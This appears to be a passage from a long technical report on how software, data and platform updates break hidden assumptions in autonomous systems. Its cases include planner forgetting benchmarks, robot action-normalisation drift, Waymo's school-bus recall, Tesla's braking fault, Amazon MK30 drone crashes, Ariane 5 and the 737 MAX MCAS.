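| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| **Diffusion Planner** (deployed version: 0.823, 48 passes) | | | |
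| All parameters retrained | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters only | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

All 12 PlanTF runs used the same 56 scenarios, with other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. The deployed version passed 32 of these scenarios and failed 24. Counting each scenario once per run, the updates lost 146 of 384 passes (38%) and fixed 56 of 288 failures (19%).

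The choice of reference model can hide these flips. Continual-learning studies often measure forgetting by comparing the final model with the model as it was just after learning each group. On that comparison, the PlanTF runs lost 116 passes and gained 117, so the average barely changed even though 233 of 576 results flipped. The comparison also doesn't show the fall relative to the deployed version, because most of it had already occurred by the time the model had learned each group.

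Some flips come from the randomness of training. Pairs of runs that used the same method and differed only in the random seed gave different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A team that finds nine lost scenarios should therefore measure how many it would lose by retraining on the same data. Even if randomness explains the nine losses, they still matter because the vehicle will drive with that particular model.

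Replay, which kept up to 512 examples from each completed group, helped, but how much depended on the planner and the order of the groups. For PlanTF, it cut open-loop forgetting from 1.91 to 0.05 m. It also cut the closed-loop fall in the main run from 0.150 to 0.074. The 56 scenarios are too few to distinguish the remaining fall from zero.

For Diffusion Planner, most of the damage came from a single group, labelled "stationary". When the model was trained on this group last, its final score was 0.828 with replay and 0.318 without it. When the group came first, replay had nothing stored yet and gave no protection, but later training repaired most of the damage with or without replay. A team that looks only at the final model could therefore conclude that replay is essential or useless, depending on the training order.

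None of the 24 runs measurably improved on the deployed version in closed-loop testing. The 56 scenarios could have been too few to detect a small gain, but on a larger set of 630, the final planners from all eight main runs scored below the deployed version. Diffusion Planner with replay, for example, scored 0.820 against 0.851. Training on all seven groups at once, which removes the effect of training order, recovered much of the loss but produced no gain over the deployed version.

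The benchmark shows that a planner can pass an open-loop release test and still drive worse than the one in service, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in industry or show that updates generally make planners worse. Li, Mao and colleagues simulated the stream of updates by dividing existing logs into groups, so the data doesn't arrive in the order a real fleet would collect it. The groups are named after scenario types, but in five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training examples carry the named type. The benchmark covers only planners, not perception, and PlanTF's "deployed version" is a model that the researchers trained themselves. They also didn't average the model's parameters over the course of training, which is a common technique, and this omission may have contributed to Diffusion Planner's collapse.

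### A safety bound whose units change

A robot's policy often doesn't output metres or radians. Developers rescale the movements in the training data so that nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1, train the model on the rescaled values, and convert its outputs back when the robot runs. The conversion depends on statistics of the training data. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give a common form of it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

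ã = 2(a − q₁)/(q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

a = q₁ + (ã + 1)(q₉₉ − q₁)/2

where a is the physical movement, ã is its normalised value, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in the training data.

Suppose a robot arm moves sideways in steps, and the percentiles are −5 cm and +5 cm. The conversion is then a = 5ã, in centimetres. A safety engineer wants steps of at most 2.5 cm, so a check outside the model keeps ã between −0.5 and 0.5. Later, the team adds demonstrations with longer reaches, mostly to the right, and retrains the model. It recomputes the percentiles, which are now −8 cm and +12 cm, so the conversion becomes a = 2 + 10ã.

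| Normalised command | Movement before retraining | Movement after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 cm left | 3 cm left |
| 0 | None | 2 cm right |
| 0.5 | 2.5 cm right | 7 cm right |

At ten steps a second, the check now allows the arm to move right at up to 70 cm/s instead of 25, although nobody has edited the check or its limit of 0.5. A fallback that sends zero to stop the arm now moves it 2 cm to the right at every step. To keep the original speed limits, the engineer would have to set the permitted range to −0.45 to 0.05, which is hard to guess from the old numbers.

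Task tests may not reveal the problem, because the model has been trained on the new scale. The arm can do its job well while the check permits movements it was meant to prevent. The sizes in the example are plausible. In the simulated tasks of *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a normalised command of 1 means a step of 5 cm when the robot grasps or stacks objects, and 40 cm when it wipes a table. A bound of 0.5 would mean 2.5 cm for grasping or stacking and 20 cm for wiping.

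Experiments on real robots confirm that recomputing the statistics can disrupt behaviour. Hong and colleagues trained a robot on five tasks one after another, in four different orders, and scored it out of 100 on each task. When they recomputed the statistics at every stage, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.7 points, even though they replayed some of the old data. When they fixed the statistics beforehand, using eight recordings that covered the movements they expected the robot to need, the average change was 0.1 points. Freezing the statistics from the first task also prevented forgetting, but worked badly when that task, such as pressing a button, covered too narrow a range of movement.

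Those scores measure task success, and the experiments didn't include a safety bound. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) infer that a bound stated in the old coordinates would need rechecking after such an update. The arithmetic above strongly supports that inference when the check acts on normalised commands.

*Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) isolated the effect of the conversion in a simulator. Tai took 28 recorded demonstrations that succeeded when replayed, kept their normalised commands the same, and converted those commands with the statistics of a related dataset. Only 2 of the 28 still succeeded. The result shows how much a robot's behaviour depends on things outside the model's parameters, but the test is closer to loading the wrong configuration file than to retraining, because no model was trained on the new scale.

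Tai also proposes a check that doesn't require the model or the robot. It converts a sample of normalised commands with the old statistics and then with the new ones, and measures how far apart the resulting movements are. For the arm above, the difference is 2 + 5ã centimetres, or 4.5 cm at the old upper limit. The check takes seconds and can be run before the robot moves, but the size of the difference doesn't prove that the robot will fail or that it is safe.

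Another option is to apply the bound after the conversion. In *DexNinja* (2026), which trains a robot hand and arm to cut, the software converts the model's outputs into changes in joint angle before it enforces limits on the joints, their speed and the workspace. With that design, new training statistics may change which movements the model requests, but they don't change a limit of 2.5 cm.

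## How can an update to one module make an unchanged module unsafe?

The robot arm that reaches too far after retraining is hypothetical, but Waymo's robotaxis had a similar failure in autumn 2025. The company updated how its cars predicted the actions of other road users, and a feature older than the update then caused some of the cars to start driving past stopped school buses.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

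Most of what is publicly known about the fault comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo wrote the report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, so the explanation in it is the company's own.

### From a new prediction to a moving car

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the software classifies a car as blocking one of these vehicles, the car can move off to let it through. This is sensible when, say, a city bus is trying to get past on a narrow street.

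The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

| Layer | Its part in the fault | Did the August release change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | The car had stopped or was stopping for the bus, so it had presumably recognised it | The recall report mentions no change |
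| Prediction | Estimated what the bus and other road users intended to do | Yes |
| Planning | Judged that the car was impeding a priority vehicle, and put moving ahead of waiting | Apparently not, since the features already existed |
| Control | Drove the car past the bus | The recall report mentions no change |

Waymo describes the driving system as a whole, so placing the judgement about impeding in the planning layer is an inference. The assumption behind the older feature is also inferred, because Waymo doesn't state it. It was probably that a car waiting for a school bus with its signals on would not be judged to be in a priority vehicle's way. As long as that held, the software's ability to rank moving aside above staying put made no difference, because the two never conflicted at a school bus.

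The remedy supports this reading. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The recall report doesn't mention a return to the old prediction method. Restoring that method would have made the assumption true again, but only until someone changed the predictor again. With the new ranking, a car should stay stopped regardless of what it predicts the bus will do, provided it detects that the signals are on.

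This failure seems to involve both an old design error and drift. The ranking looks like a mistake from the start, as the assumption about wheels on wet runways was at Warsaw. But Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so a test of the same feature in July would probably have found nothing wrong. The assumption that had kept the ranking harmless became false in August.

### Eight weeks from the first event to the last update

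The recall report gives these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in stop-arm passes, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
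| 30 October | The company's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 2 December | The company's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

By the time of the recall, every affected car had the new software. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and says no collisions resulted.

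NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. That is about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, so the twelve related citations amount to one per 1.5 million miles. The true rate of events was higher, since the police don't see every event and the one on 22 September led to no citation. Still, a test fleet that drives a few hundred thousand miles before a release could easily miss a fault this rare.

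### The incidents that came after the fix

The Austin Independent School District in Texas has cameras on all its buses, and they continued to record violations by Waymo cars. On 20 November the district's lawyer told Waymo in a letter that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those passes came after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence of whether the fix worked, because the rollout had only begun on 5 November and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

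The later illegal passes are harder to dismiss. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes the last of these in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The car stopped and sent the company's remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there were no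 crashes.

The chain of events here differs from the one in the recall report. The car relied on a remote worker to tell it whether the bus's signals were on, and the worker was wrong. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software had determined the car was in the bus's way. Giving top priority to staying stopped for an active school bus can't help when the car has been told that the bus is not active. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause.

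An incident in Atlanta may have had another cause. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. News coverage prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation on 17 October. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes a statement in which Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the problem was what the car could see. The first known event in the recall report has the same date, but Waymo says it found that event through its own monitoring, and neither document identifies the two as the same.

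*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, so some may have happened before the August release. The new prediction method can't explain any pass that happened before Waymo deployed it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to review whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

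The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query. With nine school weeks before the fix and roughly 35 after it, most incidents would still have come after the fix even if the weekly number had fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA's summary doesn't include the totals or dates needed to calculate the actual rate.

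The later incidents show that the hotfix did not stop Waymo cars from passing school buses. It is not yet known whether they share the cause that Waymo described in the recall report, and NHTSA lists finding their causes as one purpose of the query. The hotfix may have missed some situations in which a car still decides to get out of the way. Or it may have fixed that fault completely and left other existing faults, such as wrong answers from remote staff. The 12 January incident supports the second possibility, but it is only one incident. Videos from the buses can't settle the question because a car that has misjudged what the bus will do looks the same from outside as one that has received a wrong answer.

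### Waymo and the school district

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" during those hours.

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its overall safety record. It claims that in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites two independent analyses that support the general claim that the cars are safer. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes chief safety officer Mauricio Peña as saying that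 the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Waymo has also said that its cars went ahead cautiously and only when nobody was in their path, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district disputes this, and its letter describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

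In much of this dispute, the two sides are relying on different measures. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still have a fault around school buses, especially one that hasn't yet hurt anybody. The district counts how often the cars pass buses but doesn't know how often they stop correctly. Peña put school bus encounters at thousands a week across the country.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing how often each group illegally passes a stopped bus when it encounters one. When Waymo's total stood at 24 violations, Austin had issued more than 7,000 to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%. If both counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars did better than other drivers if they accounted for more than 0.3% of all encounters with stopped buses, and worse if they accounted for less. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

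For a different comparison, the district's police said that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive another. This is slightly unfair to a company that has many cars registered in its name. But the cars run the same software, so the fleet is in some ways a single driver, and one would hope that a correction after the first few tickets would reach every car.

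The district's demand was reasonable given the evidence available that winter. Nobody outside Waymo could tell what was causing the later passes, and keeping the cars away at school times would have worked whatever the cause. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. If the company is right about its injury record, some of the human-driven trips replacing its own would have had a higher risk of a crash.

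### Why a test of the new predictor could miss the fault

The recall report doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran before the August release, so we can't tell from it which tests missed the fault, or why. But there are two general ways a new predictor could pass its own tests and still cause this kind of problem.

In the simpler case, the updated predictor gets a cluster of cases involving school buses wrong that the old version got right. School buses are too rare in ordinary driving for these errors to noticeably change the predictor's average score, but a team could catch them by scoring it on school buses separately.

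An update can make an unchanged module unsafe even when the updated predictor makes no errors. Suppose a school bus stops on a narrow street, facing a robotaxi. It folds in its stop arm after 15 seconds and pulls away after 17. The old predictor looks 2 seconds ahead, so at 15 seconds, just as the arm folds in, it first reports that the bus is going to move. The new predictor looks 6 seconds ahead and correctly reports this at 11 seconds. The older feature still responds by moving the car out of the way, but now it does so four seconds before the arm folds in, perhaps while a child is crossing.

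Every prediction in this example is right, and the perception and control layers work perfectly. The fault arises because "the bus is going to move" used to mean "at once" and now means "before long". A test of the new predictor would show an improvement, and a test of the older feature would also pass if the engineers fed it recorded outputs from the old predictor. The fault shows up only when the new predictor and the older feature run together.

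Waymo's description fits either explanation. The company said that the new method led cars to determine that they were impeding a priority vehicle, but did not say whether the predictions behind those determinations were wrong.

### What an interaction test would have to contain

An interaction test runs the changed module together with the unchanged modules that use its output. For the school bus fault, the test would have to be closed-loop, so that the car acts on its own decisions, and the older feature would have to be switched on. The test would also need scenes where two rules conflict because a bus has its stop arm out and the car is standing where it might seem to block the bus or another priority vehicle behind it. A scene with the bus on the far side of a wide road would test whether the car stops, but it probably wouldn't test whether the car remains stopped.

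Each test run has to continue until the bus leaves. According to the recall report, the cars slowed or stopped before they went wrong, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The car should fail if it moves past the bus before the lights are off and the arm is in. A test that checked only for collisions would have passed all 12 cited events, because none involved a collision.

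Recording the car's intermediate judgements as well as its movements would help. If the old version judged that it was impeding a school bus in none of 1,000 runs and the new version judged this in 30, engineers would have a reason to investigate even if the car remained stopped every time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for similar records of past incidents, specifically video of each one alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. The agency also asked about the role of remote staff, and the 12 January incident suggests that a test should include them and have them give some deliberately wrong answers.

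Testing can also miss a fault because there are too few runs. If a fault appears in 1% of encounters, 50 independent runs have a 61% chance of missing it (0.99⁵⁰), and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour session with two cars. Waymo described the work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. A session that short could easily miss a fault that matters across thousands of encounters a week.

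All this is much easier to specify once the fault is known. A planner with 50 features has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and few teams could test every pair in depth for every release. If only eight of those features use the predictor's output, 364 pairs involve at least one of the eight, and many of those will be harmless. But engineers can narrow their testing this way only if they know which eight features use the output.

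## What happens when the computer, the sensors or the vehicle itself change?

Features that use a predictor's output all depend on the computer they run on, the sensors that feed it and the vehicle that carries them. A list of the features would not show these dependencies, and they rarely appear in the code. In the four failures below, engineers changed the platform or the software closest to it, and an assumption made for the old arrangement no longer held. Two of the machines, a rocket and an airliner, are not autonomous vehicles in the usual sense, but in both, software acted on sensor data without waiting for a human, and the official investigations gave more detail than carmakers usually publish.

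### A Tesla chip that had been asleep

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. In 2021, Tesla's calculation relied on neural networks that processed video on one of two on-board chips. The braking software's developers presumably assumed that these networks would run at a steady pace, whatever the car had been doing before the drive. Tesla never states this assumption, but its account of the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) suggests it by saying that the networks ran "less consistently than expected".

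On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new firmware to cars in the early-access programme for its "Full Self-Driving" beta software. The update did not change the hardware of the cars, some of which dated from 2017. It broke communication between two of a car's chips when the car woke from Sentry Mode, in which it monitors its surroundings while parked, or from Summon Standby Mode, in which it stays ready for its owner to summon it. In both modes, one of these chips is in a low-power sleep.

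Because of the broken link, the video networks ran irregularly and sometimes gave nearby vehicles a negative velocity. The car could then sound a false collision warning or brake for no reason, and a driver behind might run into it.

Tesla doesn't explain how irregular running produced negative velocities, but one possible cause is a wrong assumption about the time between measurements. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s follows another at 15 m/s, and the software is designed for a new measurement every tenth of a second. If the network skips four frames, half a second passes between two measurements and the gap shrinks by 2.5 m, to 30 m. Software that still divides by a tenth of a second calculates a closing speed of 25 m/s instead of 5 m/s. It then calculates the other car's velocity as −5 m/s, as if that car were moving backwards. The time to a collision appears to be 1.2 s, which would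 justify hard braking, when it is really 6 s.

Customers began reporting false alarms on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored older software, switched off the warnings and automatic braking, or did both. Its engineers could reproduce the fault at will by that evening and began sending out a corrected release on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, about one for every 300 cars in two days, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

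Waymo's school bus fault took weeks to surface because it was rare and nobody was in the car. Tesla's fault was frequent and triggered a chime and a warning message for the driver. Tesla responded quickly and had good reasons to turn off automatic braking, but while it was off, any driver who counted on it was relying on an assumption that was no longer true.

Catching the fault before release would have required testing whether the networks deliver results at the expected pace after every way a drive can begin. A test bench that boots the computer from cold each morning covers only one of those ways. Testing the average response time, which is used in the stopping-distance budget, is also not enough, because a network can keep an acceptable average while its results arrive in bursts. Tesla's engineers could trigger the fault reliably once they knew the sequence, so running that sequence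 once would probably have been enough, but they would have had to think of it first.

### Two Amazon drones that switched off in the air

A delivery drone has to stop its propellers after landing, so its software must detect when it has landed. Amazon's MK27, the first of its drones to make regular customer deliveries, had a lidar sensor that estimated its height and two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in at touchdown. The MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed, according to one anonymous source in a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

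The underlying assumption is that a drone is on the ground when its altitude reads zero. On the MK27, a wrong lidar reading could occasionally break this assumption without much harm, because a prong also had to indicate that the drone was on the ground.

Amazon then made two changes. The MK30, which replaced the MK27 in 2024, had no squat switches, and a later software update altered how the drone determined its altitude. On 16 December 2024, at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 returning from a practice delivery cut power to its six propellers about 217 feet (66 m) above the landing pad. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Both fell to the ground, and nobody was hurt. According to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB's probable cause was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

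The drones were probably not flying in rain, although some press accounts say they were. The NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, and an official finding should outweigh press accounts of earlier documents. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, had described the drones as flying through light rain and said the update had made the lidar easier for rain to confuse. An earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*, said Amazon itself had linked the software fault to drizzle. The NTSB record also lists "visual" conditions, but this category concerns visibility and cloud, so it doesn't rule out drizzle. The probable cause doesn't depend on rain. If the air was dry, the update produced a false altitude in conditions that any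 delivery drone has to handle, which is a more serious fault than one triggered by rain.

Amazon objects to the suggestion that the squat switches would have prevented the crashes. Its spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models.

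This objection is partly fair, because nobody has flown the December software on a drone with squat switches, and the switches could have caused other failures. Still, if the MK27's vote worked as Bloomberg's source described, a lidar error alone could not have stopped the propellers at 200 feet, because nothing at that height would have pressed the switches. Amazon has not published how the MK30 confirmed a landing in December 2024, but whatever it used instead of the switches did not prevent the wrong altitude from cutting the power.

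### What disappears between generations

One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that Amazon may have removed the switches because it changed how it delivers packages. The MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. If so, the switches had two uses. They detected landings in gardens, which the MK30 no longer needed to do, and guarded against false altitude readings, which it needed to do as much as before. Reviewers who check only whether a new model still has to do the old job can remove a safeguard that it still needs.

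The size of the loss depends on how often each sensor wrongly indicates a landing. Suppose each of three sensors does so with probability p, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three vote then goes wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about three times in a million, while a single sensor fails a thousand times in a million. Removing the other two sensors makes a false landing more than 300 times as likely, although the remaining sensor is exactly as good as it was. The real ratio will differ, since two prongs on the same drone can both clog with mud. A software update can also change p, and on the newer drone it does so with nothing to absorb the mistake.

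Amazon had described the MK30 as having redundant flight-critical systems, so that no single point of failure could cause a loss of control. It also described a separate computer that monitors the main flight controller and can hand over to a backup. This monitor protects against a controller that malfunctions, but it offers much less protection if both computers receive the same wrong altitude, because shutting down the motors is correct when a drone has landed. After the crashes, a company spokesman told DroneLife (2025) that "the overall architecture of the drone has performed as expected". That may be true, since a drone can perform as expected and still crash if the expectation assumed a correct altitude.

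There was also plenty of evidence from the MK30, which had flown 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 flights before it entered service. Amazon tested the drone for light rain by spraying it and running its motors under water, which provided good evidence about the motors but little about how the software interprets a lidar return.

Engineers would have needed to check what else used the switches when removing them, and what would still prevent a false altitude reading from triggering the command to stop the motors when changing the software. Software can provide a partial safeguard, without added weight or an extra sensor, by rejecting physically implausible readings. A fall from 66 m to zero within a tenth of a second, for example, implies a descent of 660 m/s, nearly twice the speed of sound. This check would not catch an altitude reading that drifted down slowly. Amazon paused deliveries on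 17 January 2025 to change the software, though it said the crashes were not the primary reason and pointed to dust in Arizona that could disturb altitude readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the changes on 12 March, and Kudrna said that the drone now used multiple sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

### Ariane 5 and a number that no longer fitted

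The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at a height of about 3,700 m, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Ariane 501* (1996). ESA and its French counterpart appointed an independent panel, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which traced the loss to software carried over from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

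The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Before launch, one of its functions aligns the measuring platform, and in doing so calculates the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had protected several similar conversions against values that were too large, but they left this one unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, believing the value would stay well within range.

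The Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the rocket's path during the first 40 seconds kept the variable within bounds by a comfortable margin. The software therefore depended on that trajectory, but its documents didn't include this dependency.

The alignment function's results were meaningless after liftoff, but it kept running in flight because of a feature designed for earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, leaving the function on for a while let the crew restart without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need this feature. The project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, and presumably because changing working software seemed riskier than leaving it alone.

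Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. If the variable had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 (an invented figure), it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large to convert. About 37 seconds into the flight the conversion failed, and the software shut down the processor, as its designers had specified. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason one data cycle earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, which triggered the self-destruct system.

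The second assumption that failed was that a fault would be a random hardware failure. Shutting down the faulty unit is sensible in that case, because the other unit is probably healthy, but it is a poor response to a design error that both units share. Two copies of the same program, given nearly the same inputs, are not independent checks in the way that a prong and a lidar sensor are.

Checking how large each unprotected variable would get on Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the problem. Nobody could routinely check this, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the inertial system's specification. Closed-loop tests of the full flight could also have revealed the fault, but they used simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units, as BTW Media notes in its summary of the inquiry. The faulty conversion therefore never ran. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's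 Recommendations*, the Board called for complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as feasible and realistic input data. It also wanted engineers to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. Following this last recommendation would have saved the rocket even if nobody had calculated how large the variable would get.

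Opinions differ on what kind of mistake this was. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that the failure was caused by faults in capturing the requirements of the new rocket and its environment, and in designing the on-board computing system as a whole, rather than by software errors. In Jackson and Zave's terms, he places the failure in the domain assumptions (K) and not in the specification (S). That seems right as an account of why the conversion failed, since in June 1996 the same code was adequate on Ariane 4 and fatal on Ariane 5. It is less convincing as an account of the decision to let an error in a useless function shut down a vital unit, which was a weakness on both rockets.

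### The 737 MAX and the pilots who were expected to cope

The Boeing 737 MAX tended to pitch its nose up in some manoeuvres when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

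In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this by mistake, the pilots would notice the movement and correct it. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, examined that assumption in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), after Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

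During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on its stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports the KNKT's finding that MCAS could now move the stabiliser much further than Boeing's first safety assessment had stated. The assumption that pilots would recognise and handle the problem did not change.

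The hazard rating determined how much further analysis the approval process required. Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major". According to the KNKT's conclusions, as AirInsight quotes them, this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic" rating would have required a detailed search through the component failures that could cause it, which would almost certainly have included the sensor.

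On the accident aircraft, MCAS took its data from a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor that mechanics had recently fitted. MCAS was supposed to push the nose down until the measured angle fell below a threshold, according to slides published by SINTEF (2020). If the sensor always reads too high, the measured angle may never fall that far. Each time the pilots used the trim switches to bring the nose up, MCAS could start again a few seconds later. A single mistaken movement of 0.6 degrees is a nuisance that a pilot can correct, but the crew of flight 610 faced repeated movements of up to 2.5 degrees, from a system that their manuals did not describe, while other warnings went off.

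The KNKT blamed Boeing, Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the Florida firm that supplied the sensor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced similar problems and landed safely, which suggests that the failure was survivable and that survival depended on which pilots were on board.

An adequate check would have meant reopening the hazard rating when the limit changed and assessing whether ordinary pilots who had never heard of MCAS could recover repeatedly from a full 2.5-degree movement at low speed, with all the alerts that a bad sensor produces. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. The test pilots had therefore responded to a single symptom, which the Lion Air pilots had to pick out from several. The KNKT asked Boeing to design for "a larger population of flight-rated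 pilots", as quoted in Airline Ratings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

### Sorting the four by form of drift

None of these cases fits neatly into one form of drift.

| Case | Assumption that became false | Wording that changed meaning | Assumption that came to carry more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | The video networks run steadily after every start | A "velocity" may have come to reflect a processing delay as well as another car's movement | None evident |
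| Amazon MK30 | An altitude of zero means that the drone has landed | None evident | The altitude reading is correct |
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | None evident | None evident |
| 737 MAX | MCAS moves the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees | An "unintended MCAS movement" came to include one of 2.5 degrees | Pilots will notice the movement and correct it |

Amazon first removed the squat switches, which made the drone rely more on its altitude reading. The drone flew as well as before as long as that reading was right, so the added reliance may not have shown up in any of its 6,300 development flights. The December update then made the reading wrong. With the old switches in place, the same update might have caused only a puzzling log entry. A team that looked only at the update would have found and fixed a software bug but left the drone just as exposed to the next one.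 Amazon says it did more than fix the bug.

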